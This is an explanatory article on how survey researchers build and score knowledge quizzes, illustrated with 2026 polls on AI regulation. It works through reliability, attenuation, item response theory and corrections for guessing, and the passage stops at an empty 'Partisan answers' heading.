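# Knowledge quizzes and policy attitudes in public-opinion surveys about AI and technology

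## What is a knowledge quiz, and why is one put into an opinion survey?

A knowledge quiz, which survey researchers call a knowledge battery, is a set of factual questions that respondents answer alongside questions about their opinions. Researchers combine each person's answers into a single score, which they use to judge how well informed the public is and to see whether people who know more want different things from government. Political scientists have done this for decades with questions about legislatures and constitutions. Researchers on public understanding of science have asked about atoms and antibiotics, and some recent surveys include questions about artificial intelligence (AI).

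For AI, the matter became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when large majorities in several American polls favored restraint. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Asked about pace, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

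A legislator who reads these figures may wonder whether the respondents know what the companies build, which rules already exist, or what the drawbacks of a slowdown would be. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). If 77% want to slow or stop and 69% want to stay ahead, at least 46% must hold both views (77 + 69 − 100). The two are compatible, for instance for someone who thinks the American lead is large enough to allow some slowing. But the percentages alone don't distinguish people who reasoned this way from people who never considered the two questions together.

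### From answers to a score

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries and included a set of three questions. One of the three appears here beside the question they used to measure a policy attitude, which is a respondent's stated support for or opposition to a policy.

| | Quiz question | Attitude question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Which of the following is a company known for developing AI?" | "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" |
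| Options | Anthropic, Maersk, Rio Tinto, Allianz, "I don't know" | Seven steps, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (7) |
| Treatment of the answer | Anthropic counts as correct, everything else as incorrect | No answer is correct; the number is the respondent's position |

In one of the other two quiz questions, respondents had to pick out an application of AI. The correct answer was unlocking a phone by face recognition, and the wrong options included an electric pencil sharpener. In the other, they had to pick out a feared consequence of AI. The correct answer was convincing fake videos, and the wrong options included a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles.

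Suppose someone gets these two right and answers "I don't know" about the company. Researchers normally treat "I don't know" as incorrect, so a simple count gives this person a score of 2 out of 3, or 67%. Lundgren and Tallberg instead classed respondents as having high AI knowledge only if they answered all three questions correctly, and classed everyone else as low, so a person with two correct answers is in the same group as a person with none.

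Researchers usually ask whether a respondent has heard of Anthropic as a way to measure something more general. According to Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020), knowledge scales are meant to capture an underlying general tendency to pick up and retain political information, rather than awareness of a specific set of facts. A vocabulary test works the same way, using a few dozen words to represent the thousands that the examiner has no time to ask about.

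### Three uses of a score

The simplest reason to put a knowledge quiz in a survey is to describe what the public knows. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) drew on more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked Americans over some fifty years. More than half of respondents could answer only four in ten of these questions. On one 50-question quiz, the average score was about half, but the best-informed 30% of the sample got more than seven in ten right and the least-informed 30% got only one in four. Men, white respondents, older people and people with higher incomes scored higher on average, so a national average doesn't show how much knowledge differs between groups.

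A second, more contentious use of knowledge quizzes is to decide how much weight the public's opinions deserve. Delli Carpini argued that better-informed citizens hold opinions that are more stable and more consistent with one another, and that misleading information sways these citizens less while relevant information sways them more. On this view, a majority made up mostly of low scorers is weaker evidence of what the public wants. Opponents argue that people can reach sensible positions through shortcuts, such as following an expert or a party they trust. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider went further in 1960, blaming theorists for an unrealistic idea of democracy rather than voters for failing to live up to it. Delli Carpini answered that a shortcut works only for people who know enough to choose one that serves their interests, and that experts can represent the public only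 if the public can hold them to account.

A low quiz score counts against an opinion only to the extent that the opinion depends on the facts in the quiz. In a Navigator Research poll, 48% of respondents included independent experts from outside government and the industry among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. A person can want expert testing of AI systems without being able to name an AI company, much as a person can want food inspection without knowing microbiology.

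Researchers also use quiz scores to explain why people disagree. If high and low scorers want different policies, knowledge may be part of the reason. The statistical link between quiz scores and policy attitudes is called the knowledge–attitude association, and for AI it is unlikely to run in only one direction. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mostly from North America and Europe and found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses.

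### Where the practice came from

Much of the modern worry about uninformed opinion goes back to the American political scientist Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated the figure for members of Congress at about 18 in 20, based on their recorded votes.

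More strikingly, the first interview predicted people's answers at the third as well as the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second should have been the better predictor, since less time had passed. Converse argued that only one plausible model fits this result, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer as though flipping a coin. Under that model, 13 in 20 people would take the same side twice even if only 6 had real opinions, because half of the other 14 would do so by chance. The model fitted almost perfectly for one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had truly changed their minds.

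Converse found that people who had brought up an issue on their own elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it. He used this to argue against blaming the instability on badly written questions, since the same wording worked for people who had thought about the subject. Political scientists have argued ever since over how much of the instability comes from respondents and how much from the questions.

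Unstable answers are only indirect evidence of ignorance, and later researchers wanted to measure knowledge itself. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) pointed out that political science had widely used measures of partisanship, trust and tolerance but no accepted measure of political information. The main American election survey had included very few knowledge questions between 1964 and 1980. They tested a long set of questions on 610 Americans by telephone in 1989, compared how well the questions performed, and recommended an index of five. Scholars often use this index, as Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) observed. Much of what political scientists believe about informed and uninformed citizens is based on short quizzes like it.

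Surveys of public attitudes to science also came to include knowledge quizzes. From the late 1970s, the political scientist Jon Miller and others developed quizzes on textbook facts for American surveys, and British researchers followed in the 1980s. Respondents had to judge, for example, whether electrons are smaller than atoms, or whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. The quizzes were used to describe what people knew, but also because of concern about public support for science. Britain's Royal Society argued in 1985 that wider understanding of science would benefit the whole country, and many scientists and officials expected that it would also increase support. Sociologists who doubted this, notably Brian Wynne, came to use the term "deficit model" for the underlying assumption that public opposition to a technology comes from lack of knowledge about it.

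The deficit model predicts that people with higher quiz scores will be more favourable to the technology. Surveys can test this prediction, and the evidence is mixed. Applying the model to AI policy requires the further assumption that people who want AI regulated are hostile to it. In Navigator Research's poll, however, 57% of the people who said they love AI still wanted more regulation of it. Without that assumption, a positive association between knowledge and support for regulation would not refute the deficit model.

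### The statistical terms

Checking such predictions takes a handful of statistical terms, and four invented respondents are enough to show how most of them work.

| Respondent | Quiz score (0–3) | Support for regulation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 6 |

**Standard deviation** measures how widely answers spread around their average. Average support here is 5, and the four people's answers differ from it by −2, +1, 0 and +1. The squares of those differences (4, 1, 0 and 1) average 1.5, which is the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.22. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulating AI averaged 5.28 with a standard deviation of 1.63. Respondents disagreed with one another much more in India (standard deviation 1.97) than in China (1.00).

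**Correlation**, written *r*, shows how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. To calculate it, we multiply each person's distance from the average quiz score (1.5) by their distance from average support, and add up the products to get 4. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, 5 for the quiz and 6 for support: *r* = 4/√(5 × 6) ≈ 0.73. Correlations between survey answers are usually far lower. Among Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents, trust in government and trust in technology companies correlated at 0.44, the highest figure in their table. Seeing AI as a risk and wanting it regulated correlated at only 0.11.

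**Variance explained** is the correlation squared, or *r*². For the four respondents it is 0.53. If an analyst guesses that everyone's support is average, the squared errors add up to 6. If the analyst instead uses the best-fitting straight line to guess support from quiz scores, they add up to 2.8, which is 53% less. Squaring makes modest correlations look small, so 0.44 becomes 19% and 0.11 becomes about 1%. "Explained" is a technical term here and implies nothing about causes.

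A **regression coefficient** is the slope of that line. For the invented data it is 4/5 = 0.8, so each additional correct answer goes with 0.8 points more support. Unlike a correlation, a coefficient depends on the units, so the same line has a coefficient of 2.4 if the unit is the step from no correct answers to three. Analysts can also include other factors in the calculation to account for confounders, which affect both quiz scores and attitudes. Education is the confounder they usually suspect. Comparing people with the same level of education removes education's part in the link, to the extent that the survey measures education well.

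Lundgren and Tallberg made this kind of comparison, taking account of age, education, income, perceived risk, trust and several other factors. People who answered all three quiz questions correctly scored 0.257 points higher on the seven-point scale of support for regulation than people who did not, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (0.257/1.63). With so many respondents, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not large. All the factors in the model together, including country, explained 15% of the variance in support.

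**Reliability** is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. Delli Carpini and Keeter use the classical formula *X* = *T* + *e*, in which the observed score *X* is a true score *T* plus an error *e* from sources such as lucky guesses and misread questions. Suppose quiz scores have a variance of 1.5, with 0.9 from real differences in knowledge and 0.6 from error. The reliability is then 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

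**Validity** is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose people take a quiz on the names of AI companies twice, a month apart, and their two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, but the scores correlate at only 0.1 with results on a thorough exam in AI policy. The quiz consistently measures something, perhaps attention to business news, but it would be a poor measure of policy knowledge. No formula can determine which facts belong in a quiz. When Delli Carpini and Keeter asked 111 political scientists what an average citizen should know, only one of eight broad topics, the institutions and processes of government, seemed essential to a majority (65%).

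## How reliable is a score built from a few questions?

One lucky guess changes the score by a third of the scale on a three-question quiz, but by only a thirtieth on a thirty-question exam. Longer quizzes are more reliable because, in the model *X* = *T* + *e*, the knowledge in *T* adds up across questions while the errors in *e* partly cancel. In 1910, the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula for how much reliability increases with length.

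### Reliability and the number of questions

Suppose a quiz has *k* questions, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and any two of them correlate at *r* on average. The variance of the total is then *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, which is 1 for each question plus *r* for each question paired with each of the others. Now imagine that the same people take a second quiz of *k* similar questions. Every question on the first quiz covaries at *r* with every question on the second, so the two totals have a covariance of *k*²*r*. Dividing this by the variance gives the correlation between the two quizzes:

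reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Luck on one quiz has nothing to do with luck on the other, so only real differences in knowledge can make the totals agree. That is why this correlation equals the reliability. With *r* = 0.25, three questions give 0.75/1.5 = 0.50, five give 1.25/2 ≈ 0.63 and ten give 2.5/3.25 ≈ 0.77. The result depends heavily on *r*:

| Questions | Reliability if *r* = 0.10 | Reliability if *r* = 0.25 |
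|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). If scores on a three-question quiz have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.50, the typical error is about 0.7 of a correct answer. A range of two such errors on either side of a person's score is about 2.8 points wide, nearly the width of the whole 0-to-3 scale.

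Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which they calculate from one sitting of one quiz. When all the questions have the same variance, alpha equals the formula above. Alpha is accurate only if the errors on different questions are unrelated. When some respondents look up every answer, for example, their answers agree with one another for reasons other than knowledge, so alpha comes out too high. The questions in a quiz on scattered subjects correlate weakly, so alpha is low even if each person would give the same answers again next month.

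### How error shrinks a correlation

Random error in a quiz score also weakens the score's correlation with everything else. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Random errors add nothing to the covariance between quiz scores and attitudes, because they are unrelated to anything, but they do widen the spread of both measures. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.50, only half the variance of the scores is real, so the real differences have a standard deviation √0.50 times that of the scores. The same reasoning applies to the attitude question, which gives the formula for attenuation:

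observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the quiz × reliability of the attitude measure)

Suppose knowledge and support for a policy truly correlate at 0.30, and the reliability is 0.50 for the quiz and 0.70 for the attitude measure. The observed correlation will be about 0.30 × √(0.50 × 0.70) ≈ 0.18, so knowledge will appear to explain 3% of the variance in support instead of 9%. A larger sample would only estimate the 0.18 more precisely. A ten-question quiz would raise the correlation to 0.22, and a perfect quiz would raise it only to 0.25, because the attitude measure also has errors.

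An analyst can also reverse the formula and divide 0.18 by 0.59 to recover 0.30. This correction is legitimate when the aim is to learn how knowledge itself is related to attitudes, the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and the reliabilities come from similar respondents. The margin of error must also be divided by 0.59. With 500 respondents, an observed 0.18 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.26, which becomes 0.16 to 0.45 after correction. Surveys often measure a policy attitude with a single question, however, and an analyst cannot calculate alpha for one question. The analyst must either ask it again later or assume a reliability.

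The correction can mislead if the two measures share errors. Suppose knowledge and support are unrelated, but careless respondents both fail the quiz and choose the middle of the attitude scale, which produces a correlation of 0.10. The correction would raise this spurious correlation to 0.17. The corrected correlation is also too large if the reliability estimate is too low. If the quiz's reliability is really 0.80 and the analyst uses 0.50, the result is 0.30 when it should be 0.24. The correction also doesn't remove confounders or make a quiz valid. The uncorrected correlation is the right one for predicting attitudes from the observed quiz scores.

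In a regression of attitudes on quiz scores, random error in the attitude measure makes the coefficient less precise but doesn't shrink it, while random error in the quiz shrinks it in proportion to the quiz's reliability. At a reliability of 0.50, the coefficient is half its true size. Controlling for education shrinks it further. Suppose education accounts for 20% of the variance in quiz scores. All of that 20% is real knowledge, since luck is unrelated to schooling. Of the remaining 80%, 30 points are knowledge and 50 are error, so the coefficient shrinks to 30/80, or 38% of its true size, and part of the effect of knowledge appears as an effect of education. When the quiz is short, a knowledge effect that disappears after controlling for education is therefore weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter.

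### Cutting scores into "high" and "low"

Many analysts then lose more information by splitting respondents into two groups, as in the seven-country AI survey, where only a perfect score counted as high knowledge. For the four invented respondents in the previous section, the correlation between quiz scores and support for regulation was 0.73. It drops to 0.47 if only respondent D counts as high knowledge, and to 0.41 if both C and D do.

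Four people are too few for the exact numbers to mean much, but splitting scores into two groups generally weakens a correlation. When scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median multiplies the correlation by about 0.80, and separating the top fifth from everyone else multiplies it by about 0.70. The observed correlation of 0.18 would fall to about 0.14 with the first split and 0.13 with the second. A median split makes a weak association about as hard to detect as discarding 36% of the respondents would.

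The labels are also unstable. If a quiz with a reliability of 0.50 splits people at the median, about a third of them would fall in the other group on an equivalent quiz, compared with half if the groups were random. At a reliability of 0.77, 22% still would. Two groups also can't show a curve, such as support that rises between zero and one correct answers and then stays flat. For a three-question quiz, an analyst can easily report all four scores instead, although two groups make a simple chart and a cut makes sense when people need to know a particular fact to have a view at all.

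### How Delli Carpini and Keeter chose five questions

Since scores from short quizzes contain so much error, the choice of questions matters a great deal. Delli Carpini and Keeter asked respondents 42 questions in a 1989 telephone survey. To discourage guessing, they told respondents that many people don't know the answers. For each question they calculated the share of correct answers and the item-total correlation, the correlation between that question and the score on the rest. They dropped three questions immediately. One, about the right to counsel, had an item-total correlation of −0.01, so people who answered it correctly did no better on the other questions.

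Among the other 39 questions, the average item-total correlation was 0.39. Questions that asked for a number or percentage mostly did poorly. So did some that look like obvious tests of citizenship, such as naming one's governor. Subject and format made little difference.

The final five questions came from a set of 20 that 449 respondents to the National Election Study, the main American election survey, answered in 1990 and 1991. Discrimination in the table below is a logistic regression coefficient that shows how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the score on the other questions.

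| Question | Correct | Item-total correlation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party has most seats in the House? | 55% | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| What majority overrides a presidential veto? | 37% | 0.58 | 1.67 |
| Which party is more conservative? | 57% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Who decides whether a law is constitutional? | 68% | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| What office does Dan Quayle hold? | 84% | 0.48 | 2.52 |

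A stepwise regression, which repeatedly adds whichever question best accounts for the remaining differences in the total score, selected four of these questions among its first five. The other was about the office Margaret Thatcher held. Delli Carpini and Keeter preferred the question about Quayle, then vice president, partly because about as many people had recognised earlier vice presidents, going back to 1952. The Quayle question has the lowest item-total correlation of the five because nearly everyone got it right, and very easy or very hard questions can't correlate strongly with a total. But it also has the highest discrimination, and it identifies the few people who hardly follow politics. Each standard deviation on the other questions multiplies the odds of answering it correctly by about 12, compared with about 4 for the question on which party is more conservative.

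The five questions had an alpha of 0.71, against 0.87 for a 17-question version. By the reliability formula, the average correlation between the five was about 0.33, so careful selection gave a higher alpha than the 0.63 expected from five questions with *r* = 0.25. The data also allow a check on the attenuation formula, which predicts that correlations with other measures will fall to √(0.71/0.87) ≈ 0.90 of their size when the short quiz replaces the long one. The long quiz correlated at 0.68 with interviewers' ratings of how informed each person seemed, so the predicted correlation for the short quiz was 0.61, and the actual figure was 0.62. For political participation, the prediction was 0.42 and the actual figure was 0.43.

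Researchers also checked a short quiz against what people said in discussion, rather than against survey answers. In four discussion groups with 21 people in all, scores on a four-question quiz correlated at 0.51 with how often people used political facts over about two hours. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Item response theory

The share of people who get a question right depends on who takes the quiz, and so does the item-total correlation. A question about vetoes is easy in a room of lawyers. Item response theory separates the properties of the question from those of the people. It places everyone on a scale of underlying knowledge, *θ*, with an average of 0 and usually a standard deviation of about 1, and describes each question by the chance that a person at a given level answers it correctly:

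*P*(*θ*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *c* is the chance of a correct answer for someone who knows nothing. The difficulty, *b*, is the level of knowledge at which the chance is halfway between *c* and certainty. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance rises around that level. Software estimates these values and each person's *θ* together from the pattern of answers.

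Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, fitted this model to AICOS, a 51-question test of knowledge about AI, using answers from 514 adults in Germany. One question had *a* = 1.79, *b* = 0.36 and *c* = 0.13. With these values, someone at *θ* = −1 has a 20% chance of getting it right and someone at *θ* = 1 has a 79% chance. Another question had *a* = 0.37, *b* = −0.25 and *c* = 0, which gives the same two people chances of 43% and 61%. A pollster with room for only one question should choose the first, because it separates people at these two levels much better.

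In this framework, precision also varies with a person's level of knowledge. The reliability of AICOS is 0.93 for people a little below average but 0.77 for people at *θ* = 3, because few questions are hard enough to separate experts. A quiz of three easy questions can distinguish among people who know little, but everyone else gets the same score. Pollsters use the method too. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* includes a test information function, which shows how precision changes with knowledge, for its scale of awareness of AI in daily life.

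The model requires that a single trait accounts for the answers, and that among people with the same level of that trait, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that one dimension fitted knowledge of national politics almost as well as five. They warned that narrow subjects such as tax codes might be an exception, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that one dimension is enough for knowledge of AI policy.

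### Questions that favour one group

A question shows differential item functioning when equally knowledgeable people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A gap between the groups' raw percentages of correct answers isn't enough to show this, because one group may know more.

*An Analysis of ANES Items and Their Use* (2013) examined quizzes of 14 or 15 questions from the American National Election Studies of 1992 to 2004. To test whether the questions worked the same way in two groups, Pietryka and MacIntosh fitted a model in which the questions' properties could differ between the groups, then forced the properties to be equal and checked how much worse the model fitted. The full quizzes failed for almost every grouping they tried, including gender, education and income. Sets of six questions passed for most groupings, but this is weaker evidence than if the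 sets had been fixed in advance, because the researchers had searched for sets that would pass.

In 2004, men's lead over women was 0.32 standard deviations on the full quiz and 0.58 on the six questions. In 2000, it was 0.55 on the full quiz and 0.48 on the six. Pietryka and MacIntosh concluded that the direction of the distortion can't be predicted. But the small difference in 2000 could be due to random error, which is greater with six questions than with 14 and shrinks a gap measured in standard deviations. Random error can't explain 2004, when the shorter quiz showed the larger gap. Using regression, Pietryka and MacIntosh attributed about a third of the gender gap in 1992 and 2000 to faulty measurement. That may be an overestimate, because their six-question benchmark is imprecise and misses some real differences in knowledge.

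The questions that differed most between groups were open-ended ones asking what office a public figure holds. Pietryka and MacIntosh recommend multiple choice instead, although it makes guessing easier. Questions about the parties' and candidates' positions on abortion worked well for comparing men with women but badly for comparing graduates with everyone else, so whether a question is fair can depend on which groups are being compared.

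Translation can also make a score less reliable. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, gave a 30-question AI test to 1,465 students in Germany, Britain and the United States. Among students with equal knowledge, those in Germany found a question on how AI systems represent knowledge easier, while those in Britain and the United States found a question on ethical principles easier. The researchers removed both questions. They found no question that favoured men or women.

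This check is hardly possible with a three-question poll, which has too few other questions for matching people on knowledge. A question that is easier in one country also distorts the score more when the quiz is short. If one question is 15 percentage points easier there for equally knowledgeable people, that country's average score rises by 5 points on a three-question quiz and by about half a point on a 28-question one. Unlike random error, this distortion doesn't average out in a large sample.

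### AI literacy tests and what a poll can afford

Researchers have recently built several tests of AI knowledge that are much longer than any in opinion polls. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed a 20-question test on generative AI in *GLAT* and reported an alpha of 0.80 among 355 students. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) reused the test and reported an alpha of 0.76. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues cut the three-country student test from 28 questions to ten in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, and alpha fell from 0.74 to 0.61.

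Solving the reliability formula for *r* gives the approximate average correlation between the questions on each test. We can then use that correlation to calculate the reliability of three typical questions from the test. The last row gives the American political quiz for comparison.

| Test | Questions | Alpha | Average correlation between questions | Reliability of three such questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
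| AICOS | 51 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Three-country student test | 28 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| GLAT | 20 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| AILIT-S | 10 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Delli Carpini and Keeter's quiz | 5 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Three typical questions from an AI test thus have a reliability well below the 0.50 in the worked example. One reason is that the tests cover a wide range of topics, from the steps of machine learning to legal problems. Another is that the tests were given to students, who differ less from one another than members of the public do, and reliability is lower where real differences are smaller. If the variance in real knowledge were twice as large among the general public as among students, the 0.23 for the student test would rise to 0.37. A pollster can also raise reliability by picking questions that clearly separate people who know more from people who know less, as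 Delli Carpini and Keeter did.

Some published figures for short forms look better than they are. The ten questions of AILIT-S correlate at 0.91 with the full 28-question test, partly because the full test includes them. Even if all 28 questions were unrelated, the number of correct answers on ten of them would correlate at √(10/28) ≈ 0.60 with the total. Hornberger and colleagues did, however, choose the questions using half of their respondents and evaluate them on the other half. Markus and colleagues propose an 18-question version of AICOS with a composite reliability of 0.84, compared with 0.90 for the 51-question original. The original's alpha of 0.83 is a different statistic and shouldn't be compared with the 0.84. They also chose and tested the short version on the same people, and say it needs checking on new ones.

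SAIL4ALL, a test for the general adult population, has 56 items, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the original study. In *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, Lintner (2024) notes that the test has four separate scales, which researchers can't add up into one score. The questions on what AI can do have low internal consistency, and many people appear to score near the maximum.

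Both AICOS and the student test take about 26 seconds a question. At the average correlations in the table, a quiz would need about 12 questions like those in GLAT, or 25 like those in AICOS, to reach a reliability of 0.70. At that pace, it would take five to eleven minutes. Few general polls have time for that on one topic, so two or three questions are the usual limit.

Even very short quizzes can be useful for comparing averages. In a poll of 1,000 people, random errors nearly cancel in the average score, so three fair questions can show whether one large group knows more than another. Hornberger and colleagues recommend AILIT-S for assessing groups but not individuals. Random errors do weaken the measured correlation between knowledge and attitudes, because it depends on telling individuals apart. If the true correlation were 0.30 and the attitude measure had a reliability of 0.70, three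 typical questions from these AI tests would show a correlation of only about 0.12 to 0.15.

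## How do guesses, "don't know" answers and looked-up answers change a score?

A quiz score measures willingness to guess as well as knowledge. Suppose two people each know three of the answers on a six-question quiz with four options per question. One guesses at random on the other three questions and scores 3.75 on average. The other answers "don't know" to those three and scores 3. A longer quiz reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove this difference. If both people knew 30 of the answers on a 60-question quiz, the one who guessed would score 37.5 on average and the other would score 30.

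### Correcting for guesses

Test designers have a standard correction:

corrected score = *R* − *W*/(*k* − 1)

Here *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *k* the number of options. Don't-know responses count as neither right nor wrong. With four options, a random guesser gets three answers wrong for every one right on average, so every three wrong answers suggest one lucky guess. The guesser's expected score becomes 3.75 − 2.25/3 = 3, the same as the other person's.

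The formula assumes that people either know an answer or choose at random among all the options. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on each unknown question expects 4.5 right and 1.5 wrong, for a corrected score of 4. Someone who firmly believes three false things gets 3 right and 3 wrong, for a corrected score of 2, because the formula treats one of the right answers as a lucky guess. Even for someone who does guess at random, the correction is accurate only on average. That person has a 42% chance of missing all three unknown questions, which gives a corrected score of 2.

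If everyone answers every question, the correction lowers the average but keeps people in the same order, because *W* is then just the number of questions minus *R*. Correlations with attitudes stay the same. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, applied the correction to an earlier experiment that discouraged don't-know responses, and the share of correct answers fell from 60.7% to 47.1%. They also cite a review of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" option. About half the factual questions had only two choices, so a person who knows nothing can expect to get half of those right.

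### Do don't-know responses hide knowledge?

In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2000), the political scientist Jeffery Mondak objected to the usual practice of scoring "don't know" answers as incorrect. When his statistical models treated "don't know" and incorrect answers separately, the results for the two differed, which shouldn't happen if both simply show a lack of knowledge. Mondak suggested that knowledge comes in degrees and that personality affects who guesses. A bold person with a good hunch may score a point where a cautious person with the same hunch says "don't know". His remedy, borrowed from educational testing, was to leave out the "don't know" option so that everyone guesses. Both people in the opening example would then have an expected score of 3.75.

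Robert Luskin and John Bullock replied in 2011 that people who answer "don't know" nearly always don't know the answer. In two national surveys, they randomly varied whether the questions encouraged or discouraged don't-know responses. Discouraging them produced many more correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but mostly through lucky guesses. On open-ended questions, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, the gain was real but small. *A Gap in Our Understanding?* (Roush and Sood, 2022) reports that Luskin and Bullock estimated that only about 3% of don't-know responses hide knowledge.

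Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith tested the same point more directly in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007). They asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were statistically no better than chance. If a fifth of these people had known the answer to a four-option question, 40% of the guesses would have been right, instead of the 25% expected by chance. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment and got the same result on two online survey platforms. But on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, people did say "don't know" to questions they could answer. Brown and Pope think these workers have learned to avoid mistakes because their work is checked so often.

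This is good evidence against the claim that surveys badly underestimate what the public knows. Mondak's point about comparing people still holds, though, because the guesser in the opening example scores higher even though neither person hides any knowledge. A researcher can address this by making everyone guess, which adds luck to every score, or by keeping the "don't know" option and subtracting points for wrong answers. Surveys commonly offer "don't know" and score it as incorrect, which leaves the guesser with an advantage.

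When many people answer "don't know" to a question, those who do give an answer also tend to be less confident, so more of the correct answers are probably guesses. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) compared 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation in how confident the other respondents were.

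The dispute matters for the gender gap in political knowledge because unequal guessing could produce such a gap. If men and women know the same amount but men guess on 15 more questions in every 100, men's average score will be 3.75 percentage points higher with four options per question and 7.5 points higher with two. Mondak and Mary Anderson estimated in 2004 that about half of the measured gap in American surveys came from differences like this. Later work is less clear. Shen and colleagues cite research that found no gender difference in the tendency to say "don't know", and when they removed features that encourage guessing, the effects on the gap were inconsistent.

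### Payment and extra time

Low scores could also reflect a lack of effort. Prior and Lupia (2006), in *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them*, tested this in the two weeks before the 2004 American election. They gave 1,220 people an online quiz of 14 questions on subjects such as unemployment and the candidates' tax plans. A random half could earn a dollar for each correct answer. Separately, a random half had one minute per question, and the others had 24 hours for the whole quiz, long enough to look things up or ask someone. The average numbers of correct answers were:

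| | No payment | $1 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per question | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 24 hours in all | 5.4 | 5.6 |

For comparison, choosing at random on the ten multiple-choice questions would give about 2.3 correct answers.

Prior and Lupia concluded that ordinary surveys underestimate how much people remember, and that finding political facts is a different skill from recalling them. The evidence for a separate skill is fairly strong. Among paid respondents who had one minute per question, following politics closely was associated with 2.3 more correct answers, after controlling for education, age and other factors. Among those who had 24 hours, the difference was only 1.1. People aged 60 and over did no better than people under 35 when they had one minute, but got about one more answer right when they had a day.

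The conclusion that payment makes people try harder to remember is less certain, because a minute is long enough for a web search and payment gives people a reason to do one. But with only a minute, payment did not help people with little interest in politics, who averaged 3.5 without it and 3.3 with it. Looking up answers should have raised their scores too, and their average did rise to 4.6 when they had both payment and 24 hours. Their result fits the conclusion about memory, since people with little interest in politics have less to recall.

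Prior and Lupia told everyone to guess and offered no "don't know" option, and almost nobody skipped a question, so unequal guessing can't explain the gender gap in their experiment. In the unpaid one-minute group, men averaged 4.9 and women 4.1. Differences in education, income, interest and other characteristics accounted for about half of that gap, and the rest was within the margin of error. The raw gap also varied with how the quiz was given. It was 1.3 when people were paid and 0.6 when they were paid and had 24 hours.

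### Coding open-ended answers

Open-ended questions mostly prevent lucky guesses, but their scores depend on which answers coders accept as correct. When the American National Election Studies asked what office William Rehnquist held, its coders accepted an answer only if it identified him as chief justice and named the Supreme Court, so "Supreme Court justice" counted as incorrect. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira found in their own survey that far more people could pick Rehnquist's office from a list, and they concluded in 2009 that figures like the election study's badly understated what Americans know about the court.

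Some of those people must have guessed, so strict coding understates knowledge and multiple choice overstates it. A researcher whose AI quiz asks what Anthropic does would have to decide in advance whether to accept "a tech company" as correct. Reporting the result under both a strict and a lenient rule would show how much that decision changes it.

### Partisan answers

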